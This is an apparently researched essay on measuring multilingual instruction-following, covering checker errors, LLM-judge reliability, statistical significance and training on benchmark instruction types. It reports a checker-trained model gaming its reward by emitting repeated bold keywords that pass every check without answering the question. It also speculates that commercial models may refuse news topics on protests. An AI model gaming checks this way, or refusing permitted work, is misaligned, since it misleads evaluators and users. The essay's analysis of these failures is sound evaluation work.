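A researcher who compares many languages will also find some differences by chance. Fourteen languages make 91 pairs, and even if a model were equally good in all of them, we would expect four or five pairs to have a p-value below 0.05. Chandrahas (2026) uses Holm's correction in *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons. The correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. With this correction, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant in a comparison of nine models on 14,042 questions.

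Among Indic languages, Gemini 3 Pro's scores differ most between Punjabi (299 passes) and Odia (276). A test that treats these scores as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.003, above the corrected threshold of 0.0005. But if 15 of the 22 prompts that failed in Punjabi also failed in Odia, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.0003, and the difference would be statistically significant. Publishing the result for each prompt would let anyone run the paired test.

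### Different mixes of prompts

Prompt-level accuracy falls as prompts contain more instructions, so the same model can score differently on benchmarks with different numbers of instructions per prompt. Suppose a model follows each instruction 90% of the time in every language, independently of the others. The table uses the prompt counts that Dussolle and colleagues give for IFEval and M-IFEval.

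| Benchmark | One instruction | Two | Three | Expected prompt-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English IFEval | 305 | 179 | 57 | 85.2% |
| M-IFEval French | 146 | 68 | 21 | 85.9% |
| M-IFEval Japanese | 128 | 34 | 10 | 87.2% |
| M-IFEval Spanish | 100 | 8 | 7 | 88.3% |

The model seems three points better in Spanish than in English, although it is equally able in both. For a weaker model that follows 70% of instructions, the expected scores are 59.3% in English and 66.4% in Spanish, a difference of seven points.

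The assumption of independence probably makes these estimates too low. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When Instructions Multiply* with ManyIFEval, a set of English prompts that each contain one to ten of IFEval's instructions. They measured how often models followed each instruction on its own, then multiplied these rates to predict how often models would follow several at once. The predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points for five instructions and 34 for ten. When they used rates measured in prompts with the same number of instructions, the errors fell to four and two points.

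Multiplying the rates therefore works, but the rates fall as prompts include more instructions. If a model follows 90% of instructions when a prompt has one, 88% when it has two and 86% when it has three, its expected scores are 83.1% in English and 87.5% in Spanish. The gap grows from 3.1 to 4.5 points.

The published M-IFEval scores mostly avoid this effect because they appear to be instruction-level. They can still differ if one language has more of the hard instruction types. Dussolle and colleagues report each type's average score over all models and languages. Weighting these averages by how often each shared type appears, and leaving out the all-capitals and all-lower-case types, gives 85.5% for the English mix and 84.5% for the Spanish one. The mix of shared types therefore shifts the score by only about a point, and in the opposite direction.

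Parallel prompts solve both problems if every language keeps the same ones, as in IndicIFEval's common set of 321.

### How much of a gap could come from the checkers?

Let $p$ be the share of responses that are really correct, $s$ the chance that the checker passes a correct response, and $f$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. The observed pass rate is

$$o = p \cdot s + (1-p) \cdot f.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship for LLM judges, but it holds for any checker that returns pass or fail. Suppose a model is correct 90% of the time in each of two languages, and each language's checker passes 2% of wrong responses. One checker passes 99% of correct responses, while the other passes only 93%.

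$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 89.3\%$$

$$0.9 \times 0.93 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 83.9\%$$

The second language scores 5.4 points lower even though the model is equally good in both. This difference is about as large as the gap for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 on IndicIFEval-Trans.

If the checkers are equally unreliable in both languages, they make a real gap look smaller. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a true gap of 20 points appears as 18.

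Nobody has published $s$ for the Indic checkers, but we can calculate how low it would have to be to explain each model's gap. The next table shows these values, assuming that the checkers pass 99% of correct responses in English and 2% of wrong ones in every language.

| Model | English | Indic average | Correct Indic responses the checkers would have to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% | 6.5% |
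| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3% | 87.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 76.1% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 38.2% | 53.9% |

These figures are for whole prompts. With about one and a half instructions per prompt, an error rate of 4.4% per instruction would be enough to reject 6.5% of correct responses.

Gemini 3 Pro's score also limits how bad the checkers can be. It passed 90% of the Indic prompts, so the checkers wrongly rejected at most 10% of its responses. At that rate, checker errors could account for at most 8 of the 12 points in Gemma 3 27B's gap and 7 of the 43 in Llama 3.1 8B's. The rest would be a difference in the models' ability. The same limit covers prompts that a bad translation made impossible to follow, since every model would fail them.

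This argument assumes that the checkers treat all models' correct responses alike, which may not be true. For instance, a checker that rejects Hindi numerals affects only the models that use them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response such as its format. Most of the checker faults found in multilingual IFEval are systematic.

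An error rate of 6.5% may be plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Bonás and colleagues reviewed CAPITU's verdicts and found that 17% of the failures were wrong. If a model fails 10% of checks, that means the checkers reject about 1.9% of its correct responses. But CAPITU's checkers were written for Portuguese, which puts spaces between words and uses the Latin alphabet. Checkers that compare answers with a reference can have much higher error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, while accepting almost no wrong ones. Those checkers do a different job, so the figures show only that such rates can occur in working software.

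LLM judges can make large errors in the other direction. On ManyIFEval prompts with ten instructions, 21.3% of responses followed all ten according to programmatic checks, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, passed 65.7%. If the programmatic checks were right, GPT-4o accepted at least 56% of the responses that broke an instruction.

Researchers who know $s$ and $f$ can correct a score by solving the formula for $p$:

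$$p = \frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

Lee and colleagues estimate the two rates from a sample of human-labelled responses and add that sample's uncertainty to the margin of error. In the example above, the correction turns 83.9% back into 90%. With 321 prompts, the uncorrected score has a margin of 4.0 points. If the estimates of $s$ and $f$ come from 200 correct and 100 wrong responses, the corrected score has a margin of 5.6 points. With 1,000 correct responses instead of 200, the margin falls to 4.7 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same correction, which dates from 1978.

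For the strongest models, native speakers could find false rejections with less work by reading every failed response. Gemini 3 Pro failed about 32 prompts per Indic language, or about 450 across all 14 languages. The native speakers would also need to read some of the passes, in case the checkers accepted wrong responses.

### Llama 3.2 3B and Gemini 3 Pro on IndicIFEval-Ground

On the prompts built from Indic texts, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, scored 61.4%, nearly matching Gemini 3 Pro's 62.6%. It outscored Gemini in six of the 14 languages, including Hindi (64.8% to 58.9%). On the translated prompts, Llama scored 26.9% and Gemini scored 90.0%.

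Chance might explain which of the two models scored higher, but not how close their averages are. With 5,171 Ground prompts in total, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about two points, so chance couldn't hide a real lead of 60 points.

The number of instructions explains part of it. A Ground prompt usually has one condition, though one of the templates combines a sentence count with a paragraph count. If the translated prompts have the same mix as the English IFEval, and instructions succeed independently, the translated scores correspond to following about 38% of single instructions for Llama 3.2 3B and about 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Based on those rates, Llama did 23 points better than expected on the Ground prompts and Gemini did 31 points worse, and an explanation has to account for both.

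The scores of related models suggest that the style of the response matters. The three larger Gemma models and the two Gemini models, all from Google, scored between 60.2% and 63.3% on the Ground prompts, although their translated scores range from 60.1% to 90.0%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored 75.9% and 75.8%, despite a nine-point difference on the translated prompts. If the Ground prompts mainly measured ability, the models within each family would be further apart. There are several things that models from one developer could have in common:

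- **Long answers.** Exact keyword counts are harder to meet in a long answer. Suppose a model makes no effort to control the count and uses the keyword about once every 100 words. A 150-word answer will contain it exactly twice about 25% of the time, and a 600-word answer only about 4% of the time.
- **Questions instead of answers.** Some of the tasks, such as summarising or rewriting, need a source text. If a prompt leaves the text out, a careful model may ask for it and fail, while a weaker model may make something up and pass.
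- **Refused or empty responses.** The source texts include news about protests and disputed laws. A commercial model may decline some of these topics, and an empty response fails every check.
- **Paragraph breaks.** IFEval's English prompts tell the model to separate paragraphs with three asterisks, and the checker looks for them. The template for the Ground prompts asks only for a number of paragraphs. If the checker still expects asterisks, a model that separates paragraphs with blank lines will fail.

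These explanations imply different results. If length is the cause, Gemini's failures will mostly be on exact counts, and its pass rate will rise when the prompt also asks for a short answer. Reading 50 failed responses would make any missing source texts or refusals obvious. If the checker mishandles paragraphs, nearly every model will fail the prompts that involve them.

The Ground prompts can also be used to test the checkers without running a model. Each source passage already meets the condition in its prompt, so the checkers should pass all 5,171, and any rejection would be an error. The test would miss mistakes that the checkers share with the script that selected the passages, but it would take only minutes to run.

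Without these checks, the Ground scores are poor evidence about which models follow Indic instructions best.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A gap between two averages also doesn't show how consistently a model follows instructions in either language. Most of these benchmarks collect one response per prompt. Jayakumar and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and Dussolle and colleagues used it where they could. Greedy decoding makes results easier to reproduce, but many people use models with some randomness, which makes responses to the same prompt vary.

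Suppose a model passes 90% of prompts when it answers each one once. It might always pass the same 90% and always fail the rest, or it might have a 90% chance of passing each prompt every time it answers. A company that sends each prompt ten times would get ten correct responses for 90% of prompts in the first case but only about 35% in the second. A model could therefore score 90% in both English and Tamil and still be much less dependable in Tamil.

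Developers can measure this by collecting several responses to each prompt, which also makes the overall score more precise. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, two responses per prompt reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. More responses can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which prompts were chosen. Miller advises against making the model's responses less random to gain precision, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between prompts.

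Users also word the same request differently. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with IFEval++, which adds nine related prompts to each of IFEval's 541. Three reword the original prompt, and three add an unscored request that doesn't conflict with the original instructions. The last three change a setting, such as the number of words, or move the same instruction to a different task. One language model wrote the prompts, and another used the checking code to look for faulty ones.

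Their measure, reliable@k, is the share of groups in which the model passes all $k$ prompts. The last column of the table shows the score a model would get for ten prompts if it had the same chance of passing each one and its failures were independent.

| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rewordings | All ten prompts | All ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
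| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 77.8% | 61.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 fails about one original prompt in 24, but it fails at least one prompt in more than a fifth of the groups. Still, all four models do much better than they would if their failures were independent, so each model's failures tend to fall in the same groups. Gemma 3 27B ranks 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and seventh on all ten, so accuracy on the original prompts doesn't fully predict consistency.

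A small change to a number can cause a failure. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on 48 prompts, changing only the word limits, and found that going from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of them fail. Rewording alone did less harm than adding a request or changing a setting.

IFEval++ is in English, and Dong and colleagues describe consistency in languages with few resources as largely unexplored. The English results don't show how large the gap would be in other languages. Suppose a model passes 95% of single prompts in English and 91% in Hindi, and the prompts come in groups of ten. If its failures always fall in the same groups, the gap in how often it passes all ten stays at four points. If the failures are independent, it passes all ten in 60% of English groups and 39% of Hindi ones, a gap of 21 points.

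A test of consistency needs its own margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit because they aren't independent. By that rule, IFEval++ has 541 units rather than 5,410, and GPT-5's score of 78.4% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

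Checker errors would be a bigger obstacle in other languages, because a single false rejection fails the whole group. If the checkers pass 99% of correct responses and their errors are independent, a perfect model will pass all ten prompts in 90% of groups. If the checkers pass only 93%, the model will pass all ten in 48% of groups. Systematic errors would fail fewer groups, since they would tend to cluster in the same ones. But a multilingual IFEval++ with unrepaired checkers could easily show a large difference in consistency between two languages that a model handles equally well.

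Accurate checkers would also help users directly. Dong and colleagues let models answer each prompt several times and counted the prompt as passed if any answer passed. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3 4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, which had been the most consistent open model with one attempt each. Software that has to keep to a word limit can likewise run the checker and ask the model again after a failure. In Hindi, this works only if the checker counts Hindi words correctly.

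## What passing the checks does not show

Even an error-free checker tests only its own instruction, and none of IFEval's checkers tests whether a response makes sense. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an extreme example from a model they trained to pass such checks. The prompt is a maths problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more pots for every yuan off the price. The model has to find the most profitable discount. It also has to write at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords and highlight at least six sections.

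The printed response only repeats the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold. If it goes on for 972 words, it passes all four checks. It doesn't contain the answer, which is a discount of 19.60 yuan and a daily profit of 10,404 yuan.

The checkers don't test whether a response is grammatical or on topic. This matters little in English, where a response that passes is usually both, but it matters more in languages that a model writes badly. A Swahili adjective takes a prefix that matches its noun, so "a good book" is "kitabu kizuri". If a model writes "kitabu mzuri", with the prefix for people, the word count stays the same and a search for "kitabu" still succeeds. The model could make this mistake in every sentence without losing a point. The English and Swahili pass rates may therefore be close even when the writing is much worse in Swahili.

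The checks are meant to measure only literal compliance, and they cost little to run and give repeatable results. Literal compliance also matters in itself. For example, software that reads a model's JSON will fail if a bracket is missing, however good the content is.

Programs are also better than an LLM judge at grading rules about length, format or keywords. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had programs and an LLM judge choose which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke one of these rules, the programs chose correctly 61% of the time and the judge 32%. (Ties presumably counted as wrong, since guessing would give 50%.) When the worse response failed on style or content, the judge was right 48% of the time and the programs 13%.

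### Splitting an instruction into requirements

The main alternative to checkers is to split an instruction into yes-or-no questions, called requirements, and have an LLM judge answer them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *XIFBench*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference, for 558 instructions in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. They took 93 requests from existing English benchmarks, and GPT-4o wrote five harder versions of each by adding one to five constraints. GPT-4o then split every instruction into requirements, 4.7 on average, such as "Is each section limited to 2 sentences?"

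Google Translate produced the other five language versions. To find requirements that had changed in translation, Li and colleagues translated the instructions back into English and had GPT-4o compare them with the originals. Only 0.29% of the requirements differed.

The requirements stay in English. To grade a Hindi response, the judge (also GPT-4o) gets the Hindi instruction, the English original and the same English questions as for every other language. This avoids the mismatched keywords and lost settings that affect translated checkers. The models still work from machine-translated prompts, though, and translating a prompt back into English can hide awkward phrasing.

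Li and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators on 360 responses from three models. The judge agreed with them on an average of 94.7% of requirements (96.8% in Chinese, down to 92.3% in Swahili). When GPT-4o instead gave each response a single grade from 1 to 10, and a grade above 5 counted as meeting every requirement, it agreed with them only 60.9% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it is easier to agree on one requirement than on a whole response. If the disagreements are independent, 94.7% agreement per requirement means about 77% agreement on every requirement in a response with the average of 4.7, still well above 60.9%.

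Keeping the requirements in English seems to help. According to Papernotes' *XIFBench*, a summary of the published version, agreement fell to 88.5% when the requirements were translated; in Hindi, it fell from 95.5% to 84.6%. Translation may not explain the whole drop, since agreement was also two points lower in English, where there was nothing to translate.

Agreement can also be high simply because most responses pass. The three models met about 90% of the requirements in English, so a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with the annotators about 90% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

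$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In Swahili, the three models met only 52% of the requirements, so chance agreement is much lower. If the annotated sample resembles the full results, kappa is about 0.76 in English and 0.85 in Swahili.

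The judge doesn't seem to be worse in Swahili, but its task there may have been easier. One of the three models met only 26% of the Swahili requirements, and many of its failures were probably obvious. Fluent Swahili responses with one subtle failure each would be a harder test.

The table shows the percentage of requirements met by six of the nine models. The last two rows show how often a model met every requirement in an instruction.

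| Language | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.6 | 93.3 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| Chinese | 92.5 | 93.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 87.4 |
| Russian | 92.7 | 93.0 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 83.3 |
| Arabic | 90.8 | 91.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 77.1 |
| Hindi | 92.8 | 92.0 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 59.6 |
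| Swahili | 90.8 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 73.4 | 40.9 | 10.0 |
| All met, English | 76.9 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 67.7 | 59.9 |
| All met, Swahili | 65.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 34.8 | 10.4 | 1.1 |

All of these models are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 16 points behind GPT-4o in Swahili here, but it was two points ahead on Marco-Bench-MIF, where programs grade the responses. The two benchmarks use different instructions, so both results could be right. But the judge here is another version of GPT-4o and may favour responses that resemble its own. The comparison with human annotators can't rule this out, because it included no responses from GPT-4o or Claude.

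Li and colleagues also compared five types of constraint in three models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen 2.5 72B and GLM-4-9B. Gemini did about equally well on every type in every language. In languages with fewer resources, the two weaker models' performance dropped least on format and numerical constraints, moderately on content constraints, and most on style and situation constraints (such as playing a role). If this pattern is general, benchmarks made up only of checkable instructions understate how far the performance of weaker models drops outside English.

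MAXIFE suggests the opposite, but it grades style and format by different methods, while XIFBench uses the same judge for everything. Peng and colleagues found that judges are especially bad at checking lengths and keywords, so XIFBench's judge may have missed some numerical failures. XIFBench also leaves out word counts, capital letters and other constraints that depend on the language, which may be the format rules most affected by a change of language.

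### Can one judge grade many languages?

Liu and colleagues report 95–97% consistency between people's average scores and those of MAXIFE's LLM judge, whatever the language's resource level. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, seem to contradict this. They gave five judge models the same questions and answers in up to 20 languages per task, 25 in all, and measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same when only the language changed. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that LLM judges aren't yet reliable for multilingual evaluation. The kappas in their results table are lower, averaging 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

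These kappa values understate how often the verdicts agree, because every answer in the experiment was correct. A good judge should accept nearly all of them, which brings chance agreement close to 100%, so even a few disagreements make kappa low. The next table gives the results for question answering in 11 languages. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the probability that an answer gets the same verdict in two languages.

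| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 0.36 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo has one of the lowest kappas even though its verdicts are the most consistent. Llama 3.3 70B really is inconsistent, as were other judges on harder material. On maths problems, Aya Expanse accepted only 56% of correct answers, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 60% of the time. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports kappas from 0.20 to 0.55 for one judge on six other datasets, and notes that a judge can also be consistently wrong.

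Every answer in Fu and Liu's experiment was correct, so the experiment can't show how often a judge passes a bad one. When checking instruction-following, even people find broken constraints harder to recognise than followed ones. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well judge models recognise both, people reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.92 for followed constraints and 0.74 for broken ones.

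Scores also depend on the judge. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the same responses and found that a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average between judges. The judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of items, but their kappas were only 0.53 to 0.64. They still ranked the models almost identically, so a judge can be useful for comparing models even if its absolute scores aren't reliable.

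Using a language model as a judge is riskier when comparing languages. A judge that is a few points stricter in Hindi than in English creates a language gap about as large as the best models have on IndicIFEval. A second judge could help detect this, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings…* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found widespread reliance on a single judge.

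### Training on the test's own instruction types

Developers can use checkers to train models as well as test them, and IFEval has only 25 types of instruction to train on. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test how well models follow types they haven't been trained on. It has 300 English prompts and 58 new types of verifiable instruction, such as using every standard punctuation mark or writing two statements for every question. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

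Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit IFEval's instructions, meaning they have learned to follow those instructions without learning the general skill. The drop in scores on new instructions doesn't establish this alone, because the new instructions were also chosen to be challenging. For example, keeping a ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas.

Comparing the same model before and after training gives better evidence. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on material based on 433 of IFEval's prompts. Its score on the other 108 prompts rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, but its IFBench score rose only from 26.5% to 32.0%. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to IFEval's types of instruction.

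Pyatkin and colleagues got better results on new instructions by training on more types of instruction. They wrote 29 new types and combined them with IFEval's 25, often putting several in one prompt. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, the checkers score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The table shows the results alongside scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge rates answers to ordinary requests.

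| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with checkers and a preference model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base model, trained with checkers | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Training with checkers alone improved both instruction scores but made answers to ordinary requests worse. The flower shop response is an extreme example of this over-optimisation.

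To counter it, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference model, which estimates how much people would like a response. If $V$ is the score from the checkers and $S$ the score from the preference model, the reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The training reward is now lower for a list of keywords than for a proper answer that passes the same checks. This change restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to under five. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model's instruction-following as "slightly lower", which understates the loss on new instructions.

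The trade-off may be avoidable. Peng and colleagues scored length, format and keywords with programs and everything else with an LLM judge, then averaged the two scores. An earlier version of Tülu 3 improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9% to 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2. That version started much lower on AlpacaEval 2, so it had more room to improve. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training on about 900 examples with expert-written requirements raised Qwen3 4B's scores on two other instruction-following benchmarks by 8 and 10 points.

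Leading models now do much better on IFBench. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%. Models may have become better at following unfamiliar instructions, or developers may have used the public checkers to train on these 58 types too.

Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that models' ability to follow checkable instructions is still fragile. They put 54 of IFBench's instruction types into conversations of four to ten turns, with up to three instructions to follow in the last response. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed all of the instructions in 48.4% of conversations. Seven open-weight models scored about half as high as they did on IFBench itself.

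### Does training in English carry over?

If developers train models on IFEval's instructions mainly in English, some of the gap between languages may come from that training. A model could learn to count words in English without learning to do it in Hindi. The effect would be smaller if the training transfers well to other languages.

Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They trained two models only on English prompts and tested them on Multi-IF, the benchmark of three-turn conversations in eight languages.

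| Model | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | 67.3 | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| After training in English | 79.4 | 65.2 | 54.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.8 | 43.6 | 32.7 |
| After training in English | 66.0 | 53.8 | 41.9 |

These scores combine all the languages, so they don't show which ones improved, but some of the gain must come from languages other than English. Even if a third of the conversations were in English, Tülu's English score would have to rise by 36 points to raise the first-turn average by 12. A model that starts at 67% or more can't gain that much. Results from seven languages with plenty of text are also weak evidence about transfer to Yoruba or Quechua.

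Training can also make a model worse at choosing the right language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, cites earlier work in which rewarding only correct answers made a small model stop using the intended language altogether. Adding a reward for using the right language fixed this without lowering accuracy. In the study's own experiments, a model trained to match the language of the question obeyed an explicit instruction to use the other language only 44.8% of the time. Checkers for length and keywords wouldn't detect this.

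A checker's faults would matter more if it were used to train models in other languages. A model trained with IFEval's word counter, which overcounts Hindi words, could learn to write about 175 words when a user asks for 300 in Hindi. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a large study of reinforcement learning in other languages, covers only maths, logic and puzzles, so it doesn't test this.

### Do pass rates predict usefulness?

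Models with higher IFEval scores tend to be the ones people prefer. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared 23 models' benchmark results with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by an LLM judge, had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the votes. Averaging its ranks with those from IFEval's loose score raised the correlation to 0.946, so the checks added useful information even though they don't measure quality.

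The correlation between pass rates and usefulness probably arises because a stronger model usually does better at everything, including checkable instructions. It doesn't mean that raising one model's pass rate will make that model more useful. Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised Tülu's IFEval score by 11 points, but its AlpacaEval score fell by 12. Their Qwen base model, which had never had the usual training for conversation, reached 87.8% on IFEval but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval.

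Answers can also improve without the pass rate rising. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) tested methods for selecting better training examples and found that the methods improved the quality of answers but not IFEval scores. A pass rate is therefore more useful for comparing models from different developers than for deciding whether a change has improved a particular model.

How models rank can depend on the kind of instruction. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between model rankings on instructions checked by programs and on instructions graded by judges. But Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the program-checked instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 led on the judge-graded ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth on one kind and third on the other.

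There is less evidence for other languages. *IFMTBench* (2026) tests translation with added constraints, with the instructions for each task written in seven languages. Changing the instruction language changed a model's constraint score by about five points on average, consistently more than it changed an automatic measure of translation quality. So a model can follow constraints less well when the instructions are in one language rather than another, yet translate almost as well.

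The Chatbot Arena comparison used IFEval's English prompts, so it doesn't show whether Hindi or Swahili pass rates predict what speakers of those languages prefer. To test that, researchers could have native speakers compare pairs of responses that both passed every check. If the speakers consistently preferred one model's responses, they would be judging something the pass rate doesn't measure.
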